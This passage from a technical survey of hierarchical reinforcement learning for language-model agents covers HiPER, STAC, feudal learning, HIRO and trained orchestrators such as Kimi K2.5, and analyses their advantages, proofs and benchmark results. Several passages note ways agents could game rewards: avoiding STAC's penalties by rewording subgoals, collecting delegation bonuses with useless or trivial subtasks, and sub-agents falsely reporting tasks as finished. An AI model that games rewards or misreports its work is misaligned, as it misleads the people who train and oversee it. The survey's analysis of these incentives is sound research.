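| 1 | SWITCH, find a cup | Go to the countertop | 7 − 5.5 = +1.5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| 2 | KEEP | Take the cup | 7 − 6 = +1 | |
| 3 | SWITCH, clean the cup | Go to the sink | 9 − 8 = +1 | 0 − 7 = −7 |
| 4 | KEEP | Clean the cup | 9 − 8.5 = +0.5 | |
| 5 | SWITCH, put the cup away | Go to the fridge | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
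| 6 | KEEP | Put the cup in the fridge | 0 − 0 = 0 | |

If other runs in the group had succeeded, GRPO would give all six turns the same negative advantage. HiPER's action advantages are negative only at turn 5, when the agent went to the fridge, and positive for the four good actions before it.

All three subgoals were sensible, but they get negative advantages because the final failure passes back through the whole chain. Peng and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which changes the first two advantages only to −4.22 and −6.55. Over many episodes this averages out. An agent that holds a clean cup succeeds nine times in ten, so "put the cup away" gets +1 in nine episodes and −9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. In a single failed episode, however, HiPER assigns credit precisely to actions but much less precisely to subgoals.

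The switching advantage doesn't use the outcome. At turn 3, the agent is holding a cup, but its old subgoal is still "find a cup". If L for that subgoal is 4, switching is worth 7 − 4 = 3 more than continuing. If the model gave SWITCH a probability of 0.6, switching has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) × 3 = +1.2, and keeping the old subgoal would have had an advantage of (0 − 0.6) × 3 = −1.8.

The decision to switch therefore depends entirely on the critic, which each turn gets a training target only for the option the agent chose, whether that was switching or keeping its subgoal. It doesn't learn what the other option would have been worth. One result is consistent with this concern. When Peng and colleagues paired their 1.5-billion-parameter agent with a 0.5-billion-parameter critic, success on chores with two objects fell from 91.3% to 39.3%, while overall success fell only from 95.3% to 87.5%.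 Poor action credit could also explain that drop.

### What the proofs assume

Peng and colleagues prove two results about these advantages. One is that the estimated gradient is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient of the expected return. This requires λ = 1 at both levels and a critic whose values are exactly right. Each departure from these conditions adds a term to the bias. The paper's experiments used λ = 0.95 and a learned critic, so neither condition held. The proof also assumes that a new subgoal depends only on the current state, but the model can see its old subgoal in the prompt when it writes a new one.

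The other result is that HiPER's action advantage has no higher variance than ordinary generalized advantage estimation on the same two-level agent. This result again assumes exact values and λ = 1, and it doesn't cover the advantages for subgoals or switching. The reduction occurs because HiPER compares each return with a prediction that accounts for the subgoal, and because it replaces the rest of the return with its expected value when a subgoal ends. In the example, an agent with a clean cup later earns 10 or 0 depending on what it does next. The ordinary estimate for cleaning the cup varies with that outcome, while HiPER uses the expected value of 9 either way.

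At λ = 1, the ordinary method uses the actual return to the end of the episode. Under the theorem's assumptions, HiPER's variance is strictly lower in this case whenever the subgoals and the moments of switching carry information about future returns that the state does not. Trainers usually set λ lower to reduce variance, so the theorem doesn't show that HiPER has lower variance than PPO as people normally run it.

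### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on two benchmarks. ALFWorld has six kinds of household chores: placing an object, cleaning one and placing it, heating one and placing it, cooling one and placing it, placing two objects, and examining an object under a lamp. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent gets an instruction to buy a specific product, such as a shirt of a certain colour and size for under $60, and has up to 15 turns to search, open pages, select options and buy. WebShop reports a graded score and a pass-or-fail success rate.

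The main comparison is with GiGPO, an earlier method that adds credit for individual steps by comparing actions that different runs took from the same state. The success rates below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs per method. Peng and colleagues took the GiGPO figures and the WebShop figures for PPO and GRPO from the GiGPO paper.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
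| PPO | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER also learned faster on ALFWorld, passing 80% success after about 50 training steps, compared with roughly 140 for PPO and GRPO. Its lead over GiGPO was largest on chores with two objects, at 95.5% against 79.2%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the lead was only four points, 71.4% against 67.4%, and HiPER's result had a standard deviation of nine points.

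The hierarchy plays a smaller role in WebShop because the episodes are short. In the one WebShop episode that Peng and colleagues print, the agent's first subgoal is nearly the whole instruction. On its third turn, the agent writes SWITCH and produces a new subgoal with the same requirements but with the colour moved to the front. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a change of priority, but it could equally be a change of wording, and a count of switches can't distinguish the two.

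### Separating the prompt from the estimator

HiPER changes both what the model writes and how it gets credit. To separate the two effects, Peng and colleagues also trained the other methods with HiPER's prompt format, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. With the standard prompt, the model reasons and then acts, without naming a subgoal.

| Method | Standard prompt | HiPER's prompt |
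|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | | 95.3% |
| HiPER, no penalty for KEEP | | 76.6% |

Before training, the new format reduced the model's success from 8.3% to 2.9%, possibly because the model could not follow the instructions well. After training, the format alone raised PPO's success by 13.1 points, nearly half of the 27.1-point gap between HiPER and PPO with the standard prompt. The remaining 14 points may come from the three advantages.

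The last row casts doubt on that. Of these methods, only HiPER trains with the penalty for keeping a subgoal, and without that penalty it scored below PPO with the same prompt. Peng and colleagues give no margin of error for that run, so the difference may be noise, but the comparison doesn't show that the advantages help on their own. It still needs a run of PPO with both the new prompt and the penalty.

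The penalty also has the opposite sign to the deliberation cost. Harb and colleagues penalized switching because their options shrank to single steps, whereas Peng and colleagues penalize keeping a subgoal so that agents don't hold on to it too long. They report that their agents settled into keeping each subgoal for several turns, rather than switching every turn or never switching.

### Subgoals that last one turn

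In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the released HiPER code on smaller models and found that the trained Qwen3-0.6B agent often dropped subgoals too early. On 55.3% of all turns in ALFWorld and 59.7% in WebShop, it replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The average subgoal in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns. The agent also kept some subgoals too long. On 14.7% of turns in ALFWorld, it kept a subgoal that had already lasted at least eight turns.

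By the end of one of the three ALFWorld runs, only 1.6% of the agent's outputs contained a readable set of decisions, yet it still completed 81.2% of the validation chores. A high success rate therefore does not show that the agent is using its subgoals. HiPER also scored 83.3% on ALFWorld in these experiments, compared with 59.1% for GiGPO, even though most of its subgoals lasted only a turn or two. Much of its lead over flat agents must come from something other than persistent subgoals, perhaps the prompt format or the critic.

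The two groups' findings don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues used the penalty for KEEP with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Hamidi and colleagues set that penalty to zero, so it can't have caused the frequent switching they saw. They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of Peng and colleagues' models, and improved its success by 3.9 points, but they don't report its switching rates. We don't yet know whether subgoals also collapse in the larger models.

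### Two costs that bypass the reward

Hamidi and colleagues' remedy, called STAC, adds two costs to the decision to keep or switch. The short cost is 1 if the agent switches away from a subgoal that has lasted only one turn. The stale cost is 1 if it keeps a subgoal that has already lasted at least eight turns. Otherwise, both are zero. STAC then adjusts the switching advantage:

A(STAC) = A(switch) − 0.1 × short cost − 0.1 × stale cost

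HiPER has already rescaled A(switch) to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training batch, so each penalty is a tenth of a standard deviation. If a premature switch had an advantage of +0.05, the penalty would lower it to −0.05 and training would discourage the switch, but an advantage of +1 would drop only to +0.9 and training would still encourage it.

STAC leaves the task reward unchanged because it subtracts its costs only after HiPER has computed the returns, critic targets and three advantages from the original reward. It subtracts them only from the advantage of the tokens that spell out KEEP or SWITCH. The costs never enter the return, so they can't alter the critic's values or the credit for actions and subgoals. HiPER's penalty for KEEP does enter the reward, so it affects the values and the advantages of earlier turns. Harb and colleagues faced the same choice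 between putting the deliberation cost in the reward and putting it only in the termination update.

Even with the reward unchanged, the adjusted advantage can teach the agent to keep a subgoal when switching would earn slightly more. The penalties depend on a count of turns, not on whether the agent has finished the subgoal, so an agent that achieves a subgoal in one turn gets the same penalty for moving on as one that gives up too soon. An agent could also avoid both penalties by rewording its subgoal every few turns, since each rewording registers as a switch and resets the count.

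The limit of eight turns comes from a rough average. Dividing the 50 available turns by the average of 5.61 subgoals in solved ALFWorld chores gives about 8.9 turns per subgoal. The same calculation gives 14.3 for examining an object under a lamp and 5.9 for placing two objects, so one limit can't suit every chore equally well.

### Fewer premature switches, higher success

With Qwen3-0.6B, Hamidi and colleagues raised the success rate from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. Premature switches fell to 7.3% of turns in ALFWorld and 15.1% in WebShop. The rate of stale subgoals fell from 14.7% to 9.8% in ALFWorld and from 11.0% to 3.9% in WebShop. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned poorly under every method, success rose by 23.5 points in ALFWorld and 15.8 points in WebShop.

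They also trained agents with only one of the two costs. The table gives the ALFWorld results for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Costs | Success | Premature switches | Stale subgoals | Average length in turns | Success with two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 | 23.1% |
| Short only | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.7 | 68.5% |
| Stale only | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 | 27.5% |
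| Both | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.0 | 81.1% |

The short cost, which resembles a deliberation cost applied only to one-turn subgoals, accounts for most of the improvement. The stale cost reduces stale subgoals, but its effect on success is too small to distinguish from noise.

Nearly all of STAC's gain over HiPER on ALFWorld comes from chores with two objects, where success rose from 23.1% to 81.1%. In the other five categories, the two methods were within about three points of each other. Two-object chores plausibly depend most on persistence, since the agent has to finish with one object before it starts on the next. But HiPER's 23.1% has a standard deviation of 31 points across three runs, so some of STAC's advantage may come from making a bad run less likely.

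With three runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the ALFWorld gain extends from just above zero to 16 points. The main results also use the best checkpoint from each run. At the end of training, the gain was 7.8 points on ALFWorld, with an interval that included zero, and 11.0 points on WebShop, with an interval that did not. The fall in premature switches is much clearer than the gain in success because it is many times larger than the variation between runs.

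The weight of 0.1 comes from tests on the same ALFWorld validation chores that supply the headline figure, so that figure may be optimistic. Those tests also show that fewer switches are not always better. Raising the weight to 0.4 cut premature switches to 2.2% of turns but lowered success to 87.5%.

Hamidi and colleagues did not test some simpler controls. Tuning HiPER's penalty for KEEP might have produced the same gains, though this seems unlikely because that penalty encourages switching and the problem is switching too often. A more plausible alternative is a fixed rule that forbids a switch on the turn after the agent adopts a new subgoal, which would eliminate one-turn subgoals without adding a term to training. The experiments also didn't vary the limits of two and eight turns. STAC uses fixed penalties in these experiments and doesn't enforce a limit on the rate of bad switches,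 although its full name, Stable Temporal Abstraction via Constrained Optimization, suggests that it does.

### Hierarchy inside the network

All of these language-model agents write their subgoals as text. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) instead looks for the hierarchy inside the model. It starts from the premise that a language model explores by varying one token at a time, which is inefficient when rewards are sparse. Its method, "internal RL", applies reinforcement learning directly to an internal controller, whose latent actions are signals within the network rather than words in its output. This method learned some sparse-reward tasks on which standard reinforcement learning failed.

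A latent controller wouldn't need to use tokens to state a subgoal, and it couldn't lose its hierarchy through badly formatted text. But its decisions would be harder to inspect. Hamidi and colleagues could find HiPER's one-turn subgoals by counting the word SWITCH, whereas a researcher studying a latent controller would first have to work out which internal signals mark a change of subgoal.

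## Feudal learning: managers that set goals and workers that carry them out

Feudal learning gives each level of the policy its own reward, whereas HiPER learns both subgoals and actions from the same task reward. In feudal learning, a manager chooses goals and learns from the task reward, while a worker chooses actions and receives a separate reward for reaching the manager's goals. This divides the policy into levels and adds a reward for finishing parts of the task, although only the worker receives that reward.

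### Reward hiding and information hiding

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) models a learning system on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the level below it and decides when to reward or punish that level, and is itself controlled by a higher manager. Only the lowest level acts in the environment.

The first principle of the design is reward hiding. A manager rewards a worker for doing what it was told, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Suppose the manager orders "clean the cup" when the task calls for a clean plate. The worker earns its reward by cleaning the cup, although this doesn't advance the task. If the worker cleans the plate instead, it earns nothing, even if the task then succeeds.

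Reward hiding is useful early in training, when the manager's orders are mostly bad. A worker that learned only from the task reward would get no signal until some sequence of orders happened to work. With its own reward for following orders, the worker can become good at finding and cleaning things before the agent has ever completed a chore, so it can carry out the right orders by the time the manager learns to give them.

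The second principle, information hiding, limits the information each level receives. The worker isn't given its manager's task. The manager receives only as much detail about the state as its own choices require, which might include the dirty cup the agent is holding but not which drawers the agent opened to find it. The manager also needs information on whether the worker achieved the goal and how much effort that took.

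Hiding information reduces the number of situations each level has to learn about, much as state abstraction does in MAXQ. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge two disadvantages. Without information about the larger task, a worker may miss shortcuts around its manager's plan. More seriously, the details hidden from a manager may determine what happens next, in which case its coarse state is no longer Markov. They warn that this can make the problem impossible to solve.

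A worker's reward resembles MAXQ's pseudo-rewards, but a feudal worker takes the goal as an input, so one worker can learn to pursue many goals.

### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a goal in an unknown location. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each region. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal inside the current region. The top manager can only order a search because its region is the whole maze, while the lowest level can only move.

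Each manager learns values for its orders by Q-learning, and updates them only if every level below it did what it was told. If a manager orders a move south and the agent moves east instead, the manager does not use that step to update its value for moving south.

The feudal system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many low-level moves carried out no order and the managers kept ordering impossible moves. It then overtook Q-learning and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, since a manager can send the agent straight to the part of the maze where it expects the goal. When they moved the goal, the feudal system was again slow at first because it had to learn to stop searching the old location, but it had already learned to navigate the maze. In mazes of different sizes, the advantage appeared sooner in more complex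 tasks.

The experiment was a demonstration rather than a careful comparison, since Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method, and they advise care in interpreting the results. The trained system made some wrong moves because of how they had divided the maze. On one square it went north when south was better, the same kind of mistake as taking the near door in Dietterich's two-room maze. The workers also had to learn to obey every order a manager might give, including orders that didn't help with the current goal. Learning those extra orders is wasted effort if the task never changes, so Dayan and Hinton expected feudal learning to help most when tasks change.

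### FeUdal Networks: goals as directions

The maze managers chose from five orders. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) replaced these orders with goals that the manager generates. The manager is a neural network that turns the screen of a video game into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning it learns during training. A goal is a direction in which to change this state, such as "increase the first number and keep the second the same".

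The worker earns a reward for moving the latent state in the direction of the goal. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the change the manager ordered and the change that occurred. It is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At time t, the worker's reward averages this over the last ten goals:

worker's reward = average over i = 1 to 10 of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

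where s is the latent state and g is the goal. Suppose the latent state has just two numbers, the goal is (1, 0), and the state changes by (3, 4). The cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (0.3, 0.4) also scores 0.6, because the cosine ignores distance. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one goal made the worker swim up for air.

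The manager learns from the task reward through an update that compares its goal with what the agent did over the next ten steps:

change in gₜ = Aₜ × gradient of cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ)

Aₜ is the manager's advantage. In the example, the manager set the goal (1, 0) and the state moved in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the return was better than predicted, the update turns the goal towards (0.6, 0.8), and if it was worse, the update turns the goal away from it. The manager therefore learns which directions are worth going in from where the worker went, even when the worker did not follow the goal. This works as a policy gradient only if the worker usually moves roughly in the goal direction, which the worker's reward is meant to ensure.

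Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on the task reward plus α times the reward for following goals, with α between 0 and 1. They also tested a purely feudal version, whose worker got only the reward for following goals. It did better than their other simplified versions but worse than the full system, so including the task reward in the worker's training helped.

### Results on Atari games

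In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders and avoid traps to reach a key before earning any points. A flat agent with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, took more than 300 million steps to solve the first room and made no further progress until about 900 million. The feudal agent solved the room, which is worth 400 points, in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600. Two of the goals it learned corresponded to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had specified as goals by hand.

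The manager also used a discount factor of 0.999 in this game, while the worker and the flat agent used 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value at 0.999 and 37% at 0.99. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the manager's higher discount factor, which the hierarchy makes possible, rather than from setting goals.

Among the other games, the feudal agent scored about seven times as high as the next best method in Frostbite, but the flat agent did better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. In Asterix, the feudal agent scored more than 20 times as high as Bacon and colleagues' option-critic agent, though it also used a stronger learning algorithm. The learning curves show the best five of 100 runs for each method, so they reflect well-tuned agents rather than typical runs.

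Vezhnevets and colleagues found that reducing the manager's horizon from ten steps to one hurt performance, but less than the other changes they tried. Some of the benefit must therefore come from training the two levels on different objectives rather than from planning over longer periods.

### HIRO: goals as distances

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied feudal learning to simulated robots. In their main tasks, a four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a gap to use as a bridge. In their system, HIRO, the manager sets a new goal at fixed intervals. Each goal is a desired change in the robot's observed position, including the positions of its limbs, rather than a change in a learned latent space.

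The worker's reward is the negative of its distance from the target:

worker's reward = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

Suppose the robot is 2 metres along a corridor and the manager sets a goal of +3 metres, so the target is at 5 metres. If the robot moves to 2.5, its reward is −2.5. HIRO then changes the goal to +2.5, which keeps the target in the same place. If the robot then moves to 3, its reward is −2. The reward improves with every step towards the target, whereas a cosine reward would give both steps the maximum score because both are in the right direction.

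When goals are raw positions, the worker's reward makes sense from the first step of training. In FeUdal Networks, the latent space is still changing while the worker learns to move through it, so the same movement can earn a different reward later. Nachum and colleagues found that raw positions worked substantially better than learned goals in their experiments. But someone has to know that the positions measure something relevant to the task. A robot's coordinates do, but a cup's position doesn't show whether the cup is clean.

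### Why each level's problem shifts

From the manager's point of view, the worker is part of the environment. If the worker's policy is fixed, each order leads to a fixed distribution of outcomes, and the manager faces the kind of semi-Markov decision process that Sutton and colleagues analysed. When both levels learn at once, that distribution changes during training, which is called non-stationarity.

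Suppose an untrained worker manages to clean the cup only 20% of the time when the manager orders it to. If a clean cup is worth 9 and a failed attempt is worth nothing, the order is worth 1.8. The manager may learn to prefer the order "look for another cup", which might lead to a clean one and is worth 3. A trained worker might succeed 90% of the time, which would make the cleaning order worth 8.1, but the manager's estimate from past attempts would still be 1.8. If the manager has stopped giving that order, the worker may never get the practice it needs.

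The worker's problem also changes as the manager learns. Under strict reward hiding, the reward for carrying out a given order stays the same, but the manager issues a different mix of orders, and the worker receives them in different states. For example, a worker that has practised cleaning cups at the sink may later have to clean one that the manager sent it to fetch from the fridge.

One way to deal with this is to learn only from recent experience, but a robot then has to spend more time collecting data. Nachum and colleagues wanted to reuse old experience, so they corrected the manager's records. Suppose that early in training the manager ordered a move of +5 metres and the worker moved only +2. After more training, the worker would move the full 5 metres on the same order. From the old record, the manager would learn that ordering +5 leads to a position 2 metres away, which is no longer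 true.

HIRO replaces the old order with one that would lead the current worker to act as the old worker did. It considers ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually occurred, and eight random values close to that change. For each candidate, it compares the actions the current worker would take with the recorded actions. It then relabels the record with the closest match, in this case probably something near +2, and leaves the recorded states and task rewards unchanged.

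A simpler method, hindsight relabelling, always replaces the order with the outcome the worker reached, as if the worker had obeyed perfectly. If today's worker moves by only 2 when told to move by 3, then for a recorded move of 2, HIRO's method can pick +3 as the order, while hindsight relabelling picks +2. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods in a U-shaped ant maze, over five runs each. Both led to faster learning than no relabelling, and HIRO's method did better than hindsight relabelling.

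Nachum and colleagues report that HIRO learned its tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of robot time, and did much better than earlier hierarchical methods. They say existing methods without a hierarchy could not solve these tasks.

### Two levels of language model

In a text environment, a manager can write its goals as sentences, and a worker that already understands language doesn't have to learn from scratch what they mean. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, GLIDER. Its high-level policy learns to write abstract, step-by-step plans that supervise a low-level controller. For example, the high level might write "find a cup", and the low level would choose the commands to open drawers and pick up a cup.

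GLIDER uses offline reinforcement learning, training on recorded episodes instead of collecting new ones. Recorded episodes don't change when the policy does, so a problem like HIRO's could return if the recorded plans no longer match what the low level would do. After this stage, the agent can continue to learn online. Hu and colleagues report that it adapts quickly to changed environments because the low-level skills don't depend on a particular task, the same advantage that Dayan and Hinton expected from a worker trained on many orders. They also found consistent gains in performance and generalization on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

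Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, used the hierarchy to shorten the model's input. Most language-model agents work from a growing history of everything they have done. In STEP-HRL, both levels instead learn from single steps, along with a list of completed subtasks to track progress on the whole task and a short running summary of progress on the current subtask. On the same two benchmarks, STEP-HRL performed and generalized substantially better than the baselines, and it used fewer tokens.

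This is close to information hiding, because the list replaces the details of how the agent completed each subtask. The high level therefore relies on the list being accurate. If "clean the cup" is on the list but the cup is still dirty, the high level may move on to the cabinet, and nothing else in its input will reveal the mistake unless the current observation mentions the dirt.

### Orchestrators and the reward in Kimi K2.5

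Since 2025, developers have increasingly built agents in which one language model, the orchestrator, delegates work to other models. These sub-agents have their own tools and histories, and report back when they finish. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator has only two actions. It can delegate a subtask, specifying the instructions, background information, tools and model to use, or it can finish with an answer. It never acts in the environment itself. Ruan and colleagues trained an orchestrator to imitate expert examples of delegation, without rewards at this stage.

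Reinforcement learning can also teach an orchestrator when and how to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes Moonshot's Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot says that Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor K2.6 can coordinate 300 over 4,000. Zhang treats these figures as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced.

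In Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator's reward has three parts, which can be written as

R = R(task) + λ₁R(parallel) + λ₂R(finished)

The first part depends on how well the system performs the task. The second is a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel, and the third is a bonus for subtasks that sub-agents finish. Moonshot gradually reduces the bonuses' weights, λ₁ and λ₂, during training.

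The parallel bonus discourages the orchestrator from doing everything in sequence. Early in training, delegation often fails because the orchestrator divides the work badly, so the task reward favours giving the whole job to one agent. The orchestrator may then never delegate often enough to become good at it. But the bonus can also reward starting many sub-agents that contribute nothing, such as ten agents that all search the same drawer.

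The bonus for finished subtasks makes such useless delegation less rewarding, because it is given only when a sub-agent completes something. But it could also lead the orchestrator to assign trivial subtasks, since "describe the kitchen" is easier to finish than "find a cup". And if the trainer counts a subtask as finished whenever the sub-agent says so, the bonus also rewards false reports.

A hypothetical example shows why annealing helps. A successful task is worth 1, and each of two bonuses is worth up to 0.2. An orchestrator that works alone and succeeds half the time earns 0.5 on average. A second orchestrator hands out trivial subtasks in parallel and succeeds only 30% of the time, but it always collects both bonuses in full, so it averages 0.7. When each bonus has fallen to 0.05, the second orchestrator averages only 0.4, and working alone is better. Once the bonuses reach zero, the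 reward depends only on task performance. Annealing eventually removes the incentive to hand out trivial subtasks, but it can't guarantee that the orchestrator will abandon a habit it learned while the bonuses were large.

### E3-Orch: freezing the workers

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) avoids the problem of a changing worker by not training the workers. Its orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model, proposes a milestone such as "obtain a clean cup". It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks, records which ones depend on others, and assigns each to a worker. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. When the results come back, the orchestrator either proposes another milestone or gives its answer.

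Liu and colleagues branch the training runs to find out which milestones and plans were good. They go back to a decision, have the orchestrator make a different choice from the same history, and run the rest of the task again. Comparing the branches assigns credit more accurately than comparing whole runs, which may differ in many ways besides that decision.

The orchestrator's main reward depends on how many of the runs that follow a decision succeed, adjusted for small samples. It is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher chance of success than one that failed in all of the same number of runs. A decision with no successes gets 0.5, one success in one run gets about 0.83, and two successes in four runs get about 0.92. A simple average would rank one success in one run above two in four. Replacing this reward with the average reduced performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending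 on the type of task.

A second reward compares the cost of a decision with the cost of its alternatives. A third, the completeness reward, is 1 if a milestone or plan has the required format and the system can execute it, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on whether the result is correct, so a plan could earn a 1 even if its worker returns "the cup is clean" without washing the cup. Only the main reward would penalize that mistake, and only if the chore later failed.

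E3-Orch made between 16.7% and 40.4% of its calls to workers in parallel, even though it has no explicit bonus for doing so. This suggests that an orchestrator can learn to run workers in parallel without a reward for it, at least if its plans already have to state which subtasks depend on each other. Kimi's bonus may still be necessary at Kimi's much larger scale.

On ALFWorld, E3-Orch completed 70.2% of the chores when its workers were also 7-billion-parameter models. The next best orchestrator, trained with the same settings, completed 68.8%. When Liu and colleagues replaced E3-Orch's workers with GPT-5-mini, without retraining the orchestrator, it completed 95.1%. The better workers added about 25 points, far more than the 1.4-point difference between the best two orchestrators. A single GPT-5-mini agent that alternates between reasoning and acting completed 87.1%.

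Freezing the workers keeps the orchestrator's problem stable, but it also prevents the workers from improving. HiPER trained all the parts of a single 7-billion-parameter model together and reached 97.4% on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues trained one orchestrator for mathematics, research and household tasks at once, but it suggests that weak workers should be trained too.

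### Workers that ask for different orders

In Dayan and Hinton's design, a worker can't tell its manager that an order makes no sense. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes POrchestra, a system in which the worker, called a sub-agent, can pause at any point and send its manager, the orchestrator, a message with its progress, the change it requests, and supporting tool outputs. The orchestrator can then revise the subgoal, the background information, the tools or the number of steps allowed, or it can stop the sub-agent. Unless it is stopped, the sub-agent continues from where it paused.

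Feng and colleagues tested this on GAIA2, a benchmark of digital-assistant tasks in which circumstances change while the agent works (a reply to an email may change what the user needs, for example). AOrchestra, whose orchestrator receives nothing from a sub-agent until the sub-agent stops, did worse than a single agent for two of the three worker models tested. POrchestra did better than the single agent for all three. With Gemini-3-Flash as the worker, the success rates were 39.8% for AOrchestra, 46.9% for the single agent and 53.9% for POrchestra.

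The workers' requests also provide training data for the orchestrator. After each message, a language model judges whether the problem resulted from the orchestrator's decision, such as an unclear subgoal, or from something else, such as the user changing their mind. If the orchestrator's decision caused the problem, the model writes a short hint about how to improve it. The orchestrator then sees the original situation again with the hint added, and training moves the choices it makes without the hint towards those it makes with the hint. In the cup task, a worker might report that it can't clean the cup because it wasn't told where the sink was. The hint would be to include the location, and the orchestrator would learn to do this without the hint.

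This feedback is a form of process supervision, but its reward doesn't add up over an episode, so the orchestrator can't earn more by provoking more complaints. Feng and colleagues combined the feedback with the final reward to train a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator. The table shows success rates, including those for the category of GAIA2 tasks that require the agent to adapt to changes.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 | GAIA2, adapting to changes |
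|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert examples | 72.4% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Worker feedback and final reward | 77.9% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Final reward only | 76.1% | 46.1% | 29.7% |
| Worker feedback only | 75.8% | 46.1% | 35.9% |

All but the first row start from the model trained by imitation. Worker feedback added 1.8 points on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and 3.1 on GAIA2. These gains are modest, and Feng and colleagues don't give margins of error. The method also depends on a model to judge which agent was at fault, and a worker's feedback could blame the orchestrator for the worker's own mistake. The judge can check the supporting tool outputs, and the workers aren't trained, so they aren't rewarded for shifting the blame.

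### When obedience is the wrong thing to reward

Reward hiding depends on the manager learning to give good orders, because a worker trained only to obey has no reason to depart from a bad one. Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested how much the quality of the goals matters. They used TextCraft, a text game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts items in the right order, and is rewarded only for the final item. A language model looked at example games once and wrote a program that splits them into subgoals, such as "have six birch planks". A small manager then learned to propose subgoals, and a small worker, which they call the employee, learned to reach them.

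The worker was trained first, on a reward for reaching subgoals, and the manager was then trained on the final reward with the worker held fixed. Some of the item names in the subgoals were also replaced with other names before training, so that the manager learned to set subgoals that named the wrong items.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No hierarchy | 28% |
| Manager with hand-written subgoals | 58% |
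| Manager with subgoals from the language model | 56% |
| Fixed sequence of hand-written subgoals | 24% |
| Manager with 25% of item names replaced | 9% |
| Manager with all item names replaced | 2% |

When a quarter of the item names in the subgoals were wrong, the agent did much worse than one with no subgoals. Training the manager on the final reward did not fix this. An agent without subgoals can find the right items by chance, but this worker had learned to pursue whatever the subgoal named.

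The worker reached only 29% of its subgoals when a quarter of the names were wrong, so this result doesn't quite prove that it carried out bad orders faithfully. Many of its failures came from orders it couldn't carry out, perhaps because some of the new subgoals were impossible. Bad goals can therefore do harm by leading the worker to a goal that doesn't help or by making it use up its steps on one it can't reach.

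The fixed sequence had a different weakness. Its subgoals were all correct and came from successful games, but they did not change when the worker missed one, and the success rate was lower than without a hierarchy. A trained manager learned to propose subgoals that this particular worker could achieve, which more than doubled the success rate. Lu and colleagues did not reward the manager for the subgoals themselves, and its training favoured successful plans with fewer subgoals, so adding easy ones brought it no benefit.

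One remedy for blind obedience is to give the worker some of the task reward, as in FeUdal Networks. The worker then has a reason to ignore an order to put a dirty cup away, because it would lose reward if the chore failed. But the more weight the task reward gets, the less the manager can predict what the worker will do from the goal it sets, and the more the worker again has to learn from a signal that arrives only at the end of the task.

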